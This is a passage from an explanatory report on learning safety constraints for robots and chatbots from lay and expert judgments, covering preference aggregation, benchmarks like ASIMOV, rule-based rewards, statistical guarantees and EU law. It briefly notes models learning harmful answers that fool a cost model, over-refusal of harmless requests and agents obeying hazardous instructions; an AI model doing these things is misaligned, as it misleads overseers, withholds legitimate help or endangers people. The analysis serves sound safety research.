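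Another option is to give more accurate judges more weight. Suppose a burns specialist replaces one of the five judges, and she misses 5% of unsafe actions and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Her flag multiplies the odds of harm by 19. If she flags an action and the other four call it safe, the chance of harm is 1.2%, which is enough to forbid the action, although a lone flag from one of the other judges would not be enough.

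Measuring accuracy, however, requires knowing the right answers. A thermometer can provide them for hot pans. For chatbot replies, companies often use specialists' labels as the answer key, so a rater who correctly notices something the specialists missed is marked wrong and loses influence. If specialists disagree, as the psychiatrists did, who counts as accurate depends on the choice of specialist.

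A company can also train a separate model for each group. Ali and colleagues did this for women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. The resulting models differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on toxicity or emotional awareness. Within each group, agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings would still misrepresent many conservatives.

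Separate models make most sense when only the user bears the consequences, as with a preference about swearing. They cannot resolve the disagreement between the grandmother and the father, because the two share one robot and one child. Separate models would also leave other people unprotected if a group chose a permissive model for dangerous chemistry.

### A prohibition that everybody shares

People with different goals may still avoid the same dangers. Lin and Brown, in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether an algorithm can learn these shared prohibitions from everyone's combined preferences. In their model, each person scores an episode by adding up a personal reward for every step and subtracting a penalty K for every unsafe step. Personal rewards differ, but everyone has the same penalty and the same list of unsafe steps. The algorithm is given only which of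 two episodes each person prefers, and it fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the answers.

Lin and Brown prove that this works if the penalty K is large enough. If the personal reward for each step lies between −r_max and r_max, two episodes of L steps can differ by at most 2L × r_max in personal reward. If K is larger than that, a single unsafe step outweighs any difference in personal reward, so everybody prefers every safe episode to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the learned model then also ranks every safe episode above every unsafe one.

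The proof uses the Borda count, a voting score that measures how often an episode would beat another chosen at random. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model ranks episodes by their Borda counts. If everybody prefers A to B, then A beats everything that B beats and also beats B, so A has the higher count.

The model also learns preferences that people do not share. Suppose a robot can make four kinds of delivery, each fast or slow and safe or unsafe. Everybody ranks the two safe ones first, but one household prefers fast deliveries and another prefers slow ones. The first household supplies ten times as many comparisons. On average, the fast safe delivery beats 2.9 of the other three, the slow safe one beats 2.1, the fast unsafe one beats 0.9 and the slow unsafe one beats 0.1. Both safe deliveries still come first, but the model has also learned that faster is better. With equal amounts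 of data from each household, fast and slow would have tied.

A second theorem shows that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model ranks every episode exactly as that group does. In the example with four deliveries, any share above 75% is enough. With 1,000 possible episodes, the required share can be as high as 99.9%, but a smaller majority can still distort the ranking.

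Lin and Brown tested this with simulated robots. In one task, everybody wanted the robot to stay inside a corridor, but the majority preferred it to stand still and the minority preferred it to run at full speed. The majority supplied ten times as much data. The learned reward ranked safe runs above unsafe ones but overrated runs at the majority's preferred speed. The penalty was only 10, whereas the theorem would have required more than 128 for comparisons of 64 steps. That was probably enough because an unsafe run usually spends many steps outside the corridor and incurs the penalty at each one.

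The majority's goal causes trouble when engineers add the learned reward to the reward for a new task. If they give the learned reward too little weight, the robot becomes unsafe. If they give it too much, the robot stays safe but does well only on tasks that suit the majority.

Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. Their algorithm groups answers that seem to come from people with the same goal and learns a separate skill for each goal. For a new task, a second policy chooses which skill to use at each step, based only on that task's reward. The kitchen robot might learn one skill for carrying things safely at high speed and another for carrying them safely at low speed, then switch between them to carry soup at a medium speed. Any combination of skills avoids every unsafe step if each skill does.

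The table gives average reward followed by average safety cost in six simulated environments. A reward of 1 matches that of a method given the true penalty, and a cost of 1 matches that of an agent that ignores safety.

| Method | Equal data | Majority supplies ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards, averaged over ten weights | 1.07 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.45 |
| Combining skills | 0.94 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |

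The comparison is somewhat unfair to the method of adding rewards, because the average includes weights that an engineer would reject. With equal data and equal weights, the method scored 0.82 for reward and 0.05 for cost. But an engineer who doesn't know the true safety cost would have trouble finding a good weight.

Combining skills can break a constraint that limits a total over the whole task instead of forbidding particular steps. Suppose the limit is one small spill per delivery. One skill spills a little in the first half, and another does so in the second half. Each respects the limit, but a robot that switches from the first to the second halfway through spills twice.

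### Do people share the same list of dangers?

The safety guarantee depends on everyone considering the same steps unsafe. Lin and Brown built this agreement into their experiments by generating the preferences from programmed rewards. They say it remains an open question whether real people's answers have this structure. When they reversed some of the answers at random, the agents became less safe.

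People may also agree about what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it. Lin and Brown show that the only limit everybody shares in that case is the most permissive one. If the grandmother would accept no spills in a year and a neighbour would accept five, the limit they share is five.

A prohibition that only a few people support has even less protection. The algorithm treats their penalty like any other personal goal, so a large enough majority can override it. If 5% of users object to carrying a pan over a child's head and everyone else prefers that route because it is shorter, the learned model may rank that route higher.

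The assumption is plausible for obvious physical dangers, such as those in Chang and colleagues' household scenes, on which the annotators all agreed. It is much less plausible for offensive language and images. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight safety datasets that reported where raters came from as well as their demographics. In six of them, raters' cultural region helped predict their ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics. They estimate that about 10% of the items would probably pass as safe without adequate cultural representation among raters, even though people from some cultures consider them unsafe.

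Those items included possible hate speech, stereotypes and chatbot replies, so the result is not evidence that cultures disagree about burns. Before a company pools people's preferences, it could have people from different groups label the same episodes to check whether the groups disagree about each type of danger.

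## Can public judgments and expert rules be combined?

When making a constraint, a company can have specialists supply the facts, since votes can't settle disagreements about facts. It can have other people decide what matters, because measurements can't settle disagreements about values.

### Engineers write the rule and parents set the risk

One arrangement is for specialists to fix the form of a rule and for lay people to set its threshold. In the kitchen, the rule might be

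d ≥ v²/(2a) + m

Here d is the pan's distance from the child, v²/(2a) is the arm's stopping distance, as before, and the margin m allows for the child lunging forward. Engineers choose the formula and measure the braking rate a, and the parents choose m. Because m cannot be negative, any margin the parents choose leaves the arm enough room to stop before the pan reaches a child who is sitting still.

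Parents may have no idea how many centimetres to choose, but they can say how often they would accept a burn. Suppose engineers find that the chance of the child lunging further than m metres during a delivery, before the arm can stop, is 0.01 × e^(−m/0.1). If the parents accept a probability p, the margin has to be

m = 0.1 × ln(0.01/p)

Limiting burns to one in 100,000 deliveries requires a margin of 69 centimetres, and limiting them to one in a million requires 92. Parents can decide whether each tenfold reduction in risk is worth another 23 centimetres of kitchen. The engineers' estimate is the weak point, because they will have few recordings of the rare long lunges that matter most.

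In Xie and colleagues' method, too, the designer chooses the features and the robot learns from corrections. If the designer leaves the pan's temperature out of the features, no number of corrections can teach the robot to treat hot and cold pans differently.

### Principles from the public

A company can also ask the public for principles and have specialists make them precise. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a roughly representative sample of 1,000 US adults used an online platform to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers merged similar statements, reworded them for training, and trained a model on the result.

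*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), a research paper on the same project, compares this model with one trained on principles that Anthropic wrote. The public's model showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did about as well at language and mathematics. The researchers found that its behaviour had shifted in a direction consistent with the public's principles, but they had no direct technical measure of consistency. They also had to make subjective decisions, such as how to define "the public".

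Someone still has to apply the principles to particular cases. Nearly everyone might vote for "the AI should not give dangerous medical advice", but that doesn't settle whether a chatbot should state the largest safe dose of a painkiller. A pharmacist can say what the dose is and what happens above it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from judgments on particular replies instead. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained their choices. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

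The researchers turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the automated method, a language model suggested new wording, and the researchers kept suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and wrote the proposals, which no researcher could do for a million people. In one conversation, though, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

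OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the project, describes one proposal that OpenAI adopted and two that it did not. The adopted proposal clarified that the chatbot may write political content for a broad audience, about any topic or candidate, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

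The public could propose changes, but OpenAI kept a veto. The veto makes sense for political targeting, because someone who ranks one reply at a time cannot see how a million tailored messages would affect an election. But it also limits how far the exercise lets the public decide the rules. OpenAI says it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules, and it did not check the final proposals with the participants.

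It also chose prompts on which reasonable people might differ. The results therefore show more about contested values than about dangers such as nerve agents, where the public would have less to add and wrongly allowing a request would do far more damage.

### Rules generated from pictures

In the third arrangement, a computer drafts the rules from data and people edit them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They started with video frames of ordinary scenes in homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The vision-language model then described several situations the new picture might show and wrote good and bad instructions for each, along with rules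 against the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. A program then built a rule set by keeping each rule that covered something new and did not create an ethical conflict.

The researchers also used 338,265 hospital injury reports from 2023 to generate scenarios and actions that would make an injury more or less likely. These became part of their test, ASIMOV. The robot rule sets they tested came only from the pictures.

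In the test, a language model reads a set of rules and checks whether an instruction violates them. The researchers compared its answers with 1,140 human labels of whether the instructions were undesirable. They ran the test once normally and once after telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still follow the rules strictly. The second run shows how much the rules contribute when the model's own judgment is bad.

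The table shows agreement with the human labels for some of the 339 rule sets, all given to Gemini 1.5 Pro. The Three Laws come from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov. The first forbids a robot from injuring a human being or allowing one to come to harm through inaction.

| Rules | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
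| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Nine principles written by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 after five rounds of amendment | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

To amend a rule, a language model describes a case where following the rule would be wrong, then rewrites it to handle that case. A robot surgeon that followed Asimov's First Law literally could never make an incision, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm instead. Amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but lowered the average for the Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. A possible explanation is that "minimise harm" leaves more to the model's judgment than "do not injure", and the model judged badly in the reversed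 test.

The generated rules were less useful under normal conditions than their best average, 84.3%, makes them look. The model matched 83.6% of the labels without any rules and 87.7% with the best set in the table. The wording may explain part of that gap, because without rules the researchers asked whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether it breaks a rule. The three-word rule "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Most of the agreement therefore came from the model's existing knowledge, and detailed rules mattered mainly when the researchers had corrupted its judgment.

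Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit a rule set before anyone uses it. For example, one generated rule says that the robot should not touch door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but might suit a hospital. However, the best-scoring set has about 298,000 characters (roughly 50,000 words). A parent would need more than three hours to read it and would have trouble noticing conflicts between rules. A set of 32 rules generated from science fiction scored 82.3% at about a twenty-fourth of the length. A family that wants to understand its robot's rules would give up little by choosing it.

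### Agreement with voters and prevented injuries

A rule set could match every voter's judgment and still let a robot burn a child if the voters share a mistake, such as judging a pan's heat by its sizzle. Chang and colleagues also found that a model can identify a danger and cause the harm anyway.

Other tests gave similar results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews SafeAgentBench, in which household agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another test, AGENTSAFE, even models that were good at perceiving hazards rejected almost none of these instructions. Agents can also act dangerously when they follow harmless instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a study in which Fan and colleagues checked simulated robots against safety rules written in temporal logic. Policies that succeeded at more than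 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, combined public judgments and expert rules in a later version of the ASIMOV test. This version includes questions about actions and their timing. Some scenarios are based on hospital injury reports, and others on physical limits inspired by industrial robot standards, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". Five raters answered questions about each injury scenario, and the researchers dropped those on which the raters disagreed too much.

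GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse when the question involved an action. The top score was 74% for saying how an action would affect the risk, and 66% for judging how severe an injury would be after the action. Models asked to point to pictured objects that the robot could safely handle broke the written limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

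For the videos, the raters also marked the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury, which is a question about the backward reachable tube. The researchers kept only videos for which the standard deviation of the raters' answers was below one second. This sensibly removes confusing videos, but a one-second difference still amounts to a metre of travel for a pan moving at 1 metre per second. Once somebody had pointed out what was about to go wrong, an engineer with the robot's specifications could calculate the moment more precisely.

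Models have improved since then. In April 2026, Graesser and Xu reported in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that Google DeepMind's robotics models perceived injury risks more accurately than Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, by 6% in text and 10% in video. The successor to ER 1.6, ER 2, came out on 30 July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it follows written physical limits and notices people nearby better than ER 1.6 and other leading models. It can also stop a humanoid robot when somebody approaches and restart it once the area is clear.

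Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with ER 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognizes impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when uncertain. These abilities bear more directly on preventing injury than agreeing with a voter about a picture does, but a model that passes the test could still control a robot whose gripper slips.

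### Written rules and human labels in training

OpenAI compared written rules with human labels directly in 2024, as two ways of training a language model to behave safely. Mu, Helyar and colleagues describe the experiment in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke the company's policy into short statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental towards the user". A language model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the training reward becomes

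R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i φ_i

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model, φ_i is the estimate for statement i, and w_i is its weight. A good refusal, for example, gains reward for a brief apology and loses some for a lecture.

The model trained with rules had an F1 score of 97.1, and the one trained on human feedback had 91.7. This score combines avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals. The model trained on human feedback scored lower largely because it refused more harmless requests.

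The researchers also explain why they wanted an alternative to labels. For some requests about self-harm, annotators had favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which is of little use to people in other countries. To correct this, the company would have had to relabel the data or collect more.

This result favours rules as a way to teach a model a policy, but it does not show that specialists know better than the public what is dangerous. The annotators were also supposed to follow OpenAI's policy, and the researchers judged both models against it. If the policy had wrongly allowed something harmful, the model that followed it more closely would still have scored higher.

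### A trained classifier and one that reads the rules

Rules can also guide a system after training. A conventional safety classifier learns from labelled examples. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives the written rules along with each case and decides whether the case breaks them. The ASIMOV checker works this way. OpenAI released a policy-reading classifier for text, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, but said that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate. Reading the rules for every case also takes more time and computing power, and the delay matters when a robot arm has half a second to stop.

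The two kinds of classifier differ most in how engineers correct their errors. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, the checker blocked someone from cutting a banana, citing rule 35 and classing the banana as fragile. An engineer who sees this knows which sentence to change, and the change applies from the next decision. A conventional classifier would have given the engineer only a score, so the engineer would have had to search the training data for the cause, correct or add labels, and retrain.

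But editing a rule can cause new mistakes. If the engineer adds "except food" to rule 35, the robot may also start squeezing eggs. With any classifier, a company needs to keep old cases with known answers and rerun them after every change.

A written policy helps an auditor because people without technical training can read it and object to it. But the results also depend on the model that applies the policy. On the injury scenarios, judgments based on Asimov's Three Laws matched 87.6% of the human labels when Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the laws and 92.0% when GPT-4 Turbo did. OpenAI likewise warns that its Model Spec rankings depend on which model does the ranking. An auditor therefore has to test the rules together with the model, and repeat the tests when the company replaces the model. The rule number that a checker gives also doesn't prove how it reached its decision.

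Suppose the family buys a pressure cooker, which can scald a child with steam from a distance. A conventional classifier not trained on pressure cookers needs new labelled examples, and engineers may struggle to collect enough examples of dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. With a policy-reading classifier, a specialist can add a sentence saying that the child must stay two metres away while the cooker is under pressure. The sentence helps only if the camera or another sensor can detect when the cooker is under pressure.

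Somebody also has to think of a hazard before they can write a rule against it. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) finds that safeguards based on written logic work against explicit hazards but struggle when an ordinary instruction becomes dangerous because the scene changes. For example, telling a robot to "heat the oil" is harmless until somebody leaves a tea towel beside the burner. The robot then has to move the towel or turn off the heat, so blocking its next command would not help.

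Labels and written rules can also support each other. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on only 200 pictures, each paired with a written limit and human annotations. The training examples listed every object in the picture and marked whether it met the limit, and a further round of training penalised the model for pointing to a forbidden object. The model broke the written limits less often than any of the major models they tested. It had learned how to apply a rule from people's labels, and an engineer could still change the rule because it was written in words.

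### Comparing them by the harm they prevent

None of these comparisons uses the same test to measure how much harm lay labels and specialists' rules prevent. ASIMOV scores agreement with human voters, which favours rules that reflect popular opinion. The experiment with rule-based rewards scores compliance with a company's policy, which favours rules taken from that policy. Temporal-logic checks like those of Fan and colleagues come closer because they examine what a robot does, but they would favour a constraint written by the specialists who wrote the checks.

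A fair comparison would need a measure of harm that neither group had defined. In a simulated kitchen, the measure could be how long metal above a certain temperature touches a child's skin. Researchers could train the same robot under a constraint learned from lay labels, one written by specialists, and a combination of the two, then count the burns and completed deliveries.

If one constraint allowed a burn in 1 delivery out of 1,000 and another in 2 out of 1,000, the researchers would need about 23,500 deliveries under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is practical in a simulator but would be unethical with real children. The simulator would also have to include dangers that neither group had been told about, because lay people's main advantage may be noticing dangers that the specialists left off the list.

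## When can a learned constraint be trusted in use?

A simulator can show which of two constraints leads to fewer burns. A family that is thinking of buying the robot has to decide whether one particular constraint is safe enough for its own kitchen. To justify relying on it, the manufacturer would have to show four things:

1. The labels track real harm, so a delivery that people call safe does not burn anyone.
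2. The classifier matches the labels, including in kitchens that nobody labelled.
3. The match survives optimisation, so it still holds for the actions that a robot picks when it is seeking reward.
4. Conditions in use resemble those in the tests, from the weight of the arm to the behaviour of the child.

Engineers can check the labels against a thermometer. If the judges recognise 60 dangerously hot pans out of 60, they probably miss fewer than 5%. To check the classifier, engineers need labels from kitchens not used in its training, because two frames from the same delivery are nearly identical. To check the effect of optimisation, they have to train the robot and then examine what it does, because optimising for reward turns up false permissions that a random sample would miss. The resemblance between test and use is the hardest to check because nobody knows in advance which differences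 matter. A heavier arm matters because it takes longer to stop, while repainting the kitchen probably doesn't matter unless the camera relies on colour.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose engineers test the finished robot with a dummy child, and each delivery has the same probability p of burning it. The chance of n deliveries in a row without a burn is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

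(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 deliveries without a burn, engineers can conclude that the burn rate is below about 1 in 100. To conclude that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need 30,000 such deliveries. An arm making one delivery a minute, nonstop, would take three weeks to complete them. A single burn during that test would raise the required number of deliveries to about 47,000. If the engineers changed the constraint in response, they would have to start counting again.

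A rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high. A family with three hot-pan deliveries a day would expect one burn in about nine years, but 10,000 such families would together expect three burns a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would require 3 million deliveries, which would take one arm nearly six years.

This arithmetic is right only if someone or something detects every failure. A temperature sensor on the dummy can do that, but chatbot tests often rely on human judges, and crowd raters passed 60% of the conversations that specialists called unsafe. If judges miss 60% of failures and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, they will record only about 1 in 25,000. The test then needs about 75,000 clean trials.

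Even that many trials is probably too few, because training on the judges' labels changes which failures are left. Suppose judges never recognise 60% of the unsafe replies, and training removes 99% of the ones they do recognise. Judges would then recognise fewer than 1 in 100 of the remaining unsafe replies, and the test would need about 4.5 million trials. If training removed all the recognisable ones, no number of trials would be enough, because the judges would report no failures whether the true rate was one in a million or one in ten. Only a different kind of check, such as a thermometer, a specialist or hospital records, could distinguish between those rates.

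The trials also have to be varied. If one kitchen in 100 has a layout that hides the child from the camera, a test in ten randomly chosen kitchens has a 90% chance of including no such layout, however many deliveries the robot makes in each.

Specialist knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose specialists know that a child lunges at the pan in 1 delivery out of 1,000, and that a burn can happen only during a lunge. Engineers can then test lunges alone, and 30 trials without a burn would show that fewer than about 1 lunge in 10 ends in one. That puts the overall rate below about 1 in 10,000 deliveries, which would take 30,000 trials to show by testing ordinary deliveries. This works only if the specialists are right. If children also get burned by pulling on a tea towel that hangs from the handle, the 30 trials are no evidence about that danger.

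### A guarantee about the training data

Some methods come with a statistical guarantee, which is useful only if the buyer knows what it covers. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the recordings that a robot learns from. They start with a large collection of recorded episodes, some of which are unsafe because their total cost exceeded a budget. A program learns a safety score from comparisons of short clips, then gives each episode its average score. A labeller also says whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes went over budget.

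The method starts with the 15% of episodes that have the highest scores, which will include about 30 of the 200 labelled ones. Suppose the engineers want no more than a quarter of this group to be unsafe. If more than a quarter were unsafe, a random sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe episodes less than 10% of the time. So if the labeller finds four or fewer, the method certifies the group and tests slightly larger ones until one fails. The robot learns by imitating the episodes in the last group that passed.

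The method guarantees at most a 10% chance of certifying a group that is more than a quarter unsafe. A quarter is a lot, but 200 labels cannot support a much stricter limit. Even if all 30 labelled episodes from the group were safe, the method could not certify a limit of 5%, because a group that was 5% unsafe would produce 30 safe episodes 21% of the time. The method would need about 300 labels to have a chance of certifying a limit of 5%, and about 150,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

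In tests on 15 simulated tasks, the method certified a group in only four. In the other 11, it returned a cautious selection marked as uncertified, which is desirable in a safety method. Robots that learned from its selections kept their average cost within budget in 12 of the 15 tasks.

But a robot that imitates safe recordings can still be unsafe. For a simulated swimming robot, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, although the method had not certified the selection. The robot that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Haroon and Fleming also trained robots only on episodes that were within budget, and these robots still exceeded the budget in three of 20 tasks, partly because they copied the episodes imperfectly.

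The 10% limit applies to the chance that the method issues a false certificate, not to the chance that a certificate it has issued is false. When Haroon and Fleming repeated the sampling many times on one task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. The guarantee would therefore not hold for a company that kept drawing new samples until one passed.

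In all these experiments, the benchmark's own cost function acted as the labeller, supplying both the comparisons and the 200 answers. Haroon and Fleming chose this to separate the algorithm's errors from the labeller's. They also simulated a noisy labeller, which made the selection less precise but did not lead to false certificates. That noise was random, however, so the result does not extend to errors that all judges share. If the judges all believed that a silent pan was cool, for example, the method could certify a collection containing many burns.

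### A guarantee about the finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, test the model itself after training. They build on Safe RLHF, which limits a language model's average learned cost, and set aside some prompts before training. Afterwards, the cost model scores the trained model's answers to these prompts, and the researchers calculate an upper bound on the average:

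U = (mean score) + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of answers, and t depends on the confidence required (about 1.28 for 90%). If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company can go back to an earlier model. Suppose the limit is 0, the mean is −0.1 and the standard deviation is 3. With 4,000 answers, U is −0.04 and the model passes, but with 400 answers, U is +0.09 and it fails.

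The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small model, and none of the resulting models broke the limit. By the rule of three, 30 trials without a failure imply a failure rate below about 10%, which is just enough to support the method's 10% guarantee.

The test has a serious weakness because it uses the same cost model as the training. If the language model has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, the test will pass them. To find out whether the cost model still matches human judgment after optimisation, the researchers would need people to judge the trained model's answers afresh.

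The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues used to set the zero point, so an average cost below zero need not mean that people would call the answers safe. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

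### A guarantee during training

A model can also do harm while it is still learning if people see the answers it tries out. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps every version of the model within its safety limits, including the slightly altered versions used for experiments.

The method maximises

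(average reward) + η Σ_i ln(margin_i)

where margin_i is the distance between the model's average safety and limit i. The logarithm falls steeply as a margin approaches zero. With η at 0.05, a small loss of margin costs a twentieth as much as an equal loss of reward when the margin is 1, but five times as much when it is 0.01. The program estimates each margin from people's answers, subtracts an allowance for error, and makes each update small enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

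Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no version of the model breaks a limit at any point in training. The proof rests on several assumptions. Training must start from a model known to be safe by some margin. The program must be given a bound on how sharply the model's behaviour can change when its parameters change, and near any limit there must be some change that moves the model away from it. The program must also be given the relationship between a reply's true safety and the probability that a person will call it safe, for instance the Bradley-Terry formula. If people fail to recognise a danger and call the reply safe, the program will overestimate the model's safety margin and move the model closer to the danger.

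The number of human answers is a more immediate obstacle. It grows in proportion to

ε^(−8) + d^5 ε^(−7)

apart from slower-growing factors, where ε is how close to the best safe policy the model has to get and d is the number of parameters that training can adjust. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling d multiplies the second by 32.

The main experiment used a language model with 3 billion parameters but trained only eight added parameters. Each run had 300 updates, and the settings imply about 157 million answers from judges. At ten seconds per answer, people would need more than 200 years of full-time work to give that many. The answers came instead from simulated judges based on the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF.

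In that experiment, none of the versions had an estimated margin below zero, whereas 43.5% of the versions from an earlier method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.94 for the earlier method. The smallest estimated margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so a slight violation is possible. The limits also apply only to average harm, as in Safe RLHF. Chen and colleagues showed that safe exploration from yes-or-no answers is possible in principle, but it requires more answers than any company could collect from people.

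### Protections while the system is running

Because tests always leave some risk, engineers also need to limit what happens when a learned constraint is wrong.

One protection is to treat doubtful cases as forbidden. Engineers can find these cases by training several classifiers separately and comparing their estimates. Suppose four of them put the chance of a burn at 0.2% and the fifth puts it at 3%. The average is 0.76%, which a 1% threshold would allow, but a cautious robot would forbid the action because one estimate is above the threshold. This works only if the robot has something safe to do instead, such as holding the pan over the counter. It also doesn't protect against a mistake in the labels, since all five classifiers would have learned it.

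The robot can also refer a doubtful case to a person. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and refers 1% of them would ask a question every ten seconds, and most people would soon approve everything without looking. Asking before the delivery starts is better, because the person has time to think and the pan is still on the stove. In Tempe and San Francisco, the people who were supposed to help were either not watching or connected too late. The question also has to go to somebody who can answer it. A father can decide whether the robot may carry soup past the high chair, but he can't tell whether two medicines are safe together.

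An outer limit written by specialists gives stronger protection. The robot performs an action only if the learned constraint and the outer limit both allow it, so learning can add prohibitions but cannot remove any that the specialists wrote. This can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose 300 clean deliveries show that the learned constraint alone fails less than once in 100, and 300 deliberately dangerous commands show that the outer limit stops at least 99% of the dangerous actions that the learned constraint lets through. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate below 1 in 10,000, with about 90% confidence, but this is valid only if the two fail independently. If both rely on the same camera, a smear on the lens could make both fail. Specialists also have to write any exceptions to the outer limit, such as permission to pick up a hot pan that has fallen beside the child,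 because the robot cannot learn them.

Engineers need to relearn or at least retest the constraint when the robot or the household changes. The robot may get a new gripper or a software update, or a child who could only crawl during the tests may now be able to run and reach the worktop. Until the new tests are complete, the robot could keep working at a lower speed and with a wider margin.

A robot should keep a record of what it detected and which rule or score decided its action. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative could tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

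### What the law and standards require

In the European Union, the main law on such a forklift will be Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Some guides still give the original date of 14 January, which was later officially corrected, as a table from the consultancy IBF Solutions shows. The Regulation exempts many electrical household appliances that other EU laws cover, so it applies more clearly to a warehouse robot than to a kitchen robot. It also covers software sold separately as a safety component, according to IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*.

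Under the Regulation, the manufacturer can check its own compliance for most machinery. But if a machine-learning system performs a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to examine the design, approve the manufacturer's full quality system or verify each unit.

It is less clear which learned constraints this covers, because the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", as Cristal Standards (2025) notes on its company blog. A constraint that keeps learning from a household's corrections seems to qualify. A manufacturer could argue that a classifier trained once and then frozen does not evolve, but most of the risks in this section still apply to it. The four conditions would be a more sensible basis for deciding who needs an independent assessment than whether the software changes after sale.

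The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would have added its own requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of the part of the Act where those requirements apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, manufacturers will in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028, including risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

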